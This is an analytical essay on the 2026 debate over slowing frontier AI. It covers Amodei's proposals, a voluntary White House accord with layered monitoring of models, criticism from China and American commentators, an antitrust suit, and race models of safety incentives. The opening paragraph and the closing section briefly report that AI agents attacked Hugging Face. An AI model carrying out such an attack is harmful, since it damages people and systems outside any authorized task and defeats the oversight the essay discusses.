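In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents behaving like those that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

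He proposed three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators the same sort of continuing access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to it immediately. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, which he said required coordination across the industry and some help from governments. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments.

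So the step that Anthropic took alone need not slow it much, while the steps that would directly limit its speed depended on others. This is what one would expect from a company that feared a handicap. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin makes a similar point about OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose leaders within a day endorsed the idea of slowing down. He says that none of the companies wanted to go first without some assurance that the others wouldn't take advantage. AI shares also fell that week, which gave the companies another reason to hesitate.

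*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. The leading laboratories will need to earn profits on their share of that, and impatient customers can switch to cheaper open-weight models. But OpenAI said it would delay going public until it could make confident decisions about safety. It was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so it could afford to wait.

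### What governments and critics made of it

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

- Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
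- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- A committee of independent directors oversees all of them and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary, and a company that ignored it would face no legal penalty. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. It gives every signatory roughly the same obligations, which should make each a little less afraid of being the only careful one, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump had already written that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and promised not to slow the technology down.

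In November Amodei went further and outlined a law with five elements. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without people, and would pace frontier development more generally. He wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had voluntarily taken first steps towards all five, but he still wanted a law.

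China's government reacted angrily to the September essay, which also asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or the equipment to make them. The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Chinese researchers complained that Amodei wanted both to cooperate with China and to hold it back.

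The race models suggest that both sides are partly right. In the version where capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is the lead and e is the enmity. Chip controls may increase both. If the lead grows from 0.3 to 0.4 while enmity grows from 0.6 to 0.8, the leader's safety level stays at 0.5. The controls improve safety only if the lead grows proportionally more than enmity does.

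Prospects for the third step are mixed. Amodei welcomed the White House's moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

American critics attacked the plan from opposite directions. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) calls slowing down self-sabotage and argues that the proposed inspections and the power to withdraw a model don't suit open-weight models. China already leads in these, and people downloaded its Qwen models three billion times in six months. His objection is fair against a slowdown that binds only America, but weaker against Amodei's full plan, which includes keeping advanced chips from China and seeking an agreement with it.

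Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, which wants the government to require practices the company already follows. He also doubts that evaluators can stay independent if they work beside people who earn far more and might hire them. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei offers as a comparison, have power only because the law gives it to them.

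Karpf's point about enforcement is a good one, and Amodei seems to agree with at least part of it, since he wants legislation. The charge of self-interest is harder to weigh. A company would ask for rules that bound its rivals whether it sincerely wanted to be careful or wanted to burden them, and its public statements could be the same in either case.

American antitrust law may also prevent a coordinated pause, as Felstead (2026) warned in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. On 18 September, less than a week after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work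 need not wait for one.

The suit may well fail, because agreeing in public is not the same as making a deal. But companies that fear such suits will be slower to discuss joint limits, and a company that can't agree on limits with its rivals must either slow down alone or not slow down at all.

### Fear of a handicap and a real one

Developers have said they feel pressure to keep up, and two have written it into their policies. This pressure doesn't show that control puts them at much of a disadvantage. In Armstrong's model, teams respond to what they believe about the race. Suppose five bitter rivals don't know their own capabilities, and µ, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners, is 10. If they knew this value, they would all choose complete safety. If they all wrongly believed that µ was 2, they would choose a safety level of 0.4 and accept a 60% chance of disaster. None would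 gain an advantage, because all would have cut their precautions equally.

Companies also have reasons to misstate how much competitive pressure they face. One that has dropped a promise may prefer to blame its competitors, and one that wants regulation may exaggerate how hard it is to be careful alone. Competition can also encourage safety work. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the rush to release new models has given developers powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. This is most plausible for tools that customers notice.

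Better evidence would come from companies that accepted a delay and kept competing. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. If so, Anthropic made these sacrifices and still had a model tied for first place on Epoch AI's index in October. The other model in the tie was from OpenAI, which had paused training after the attack on Hugging Face. The pause evidently did not end OpenAI's ability to compete, but OpenAI may have done most of the work on that model beforehand, in which case any lasting loss would show up only in later models.
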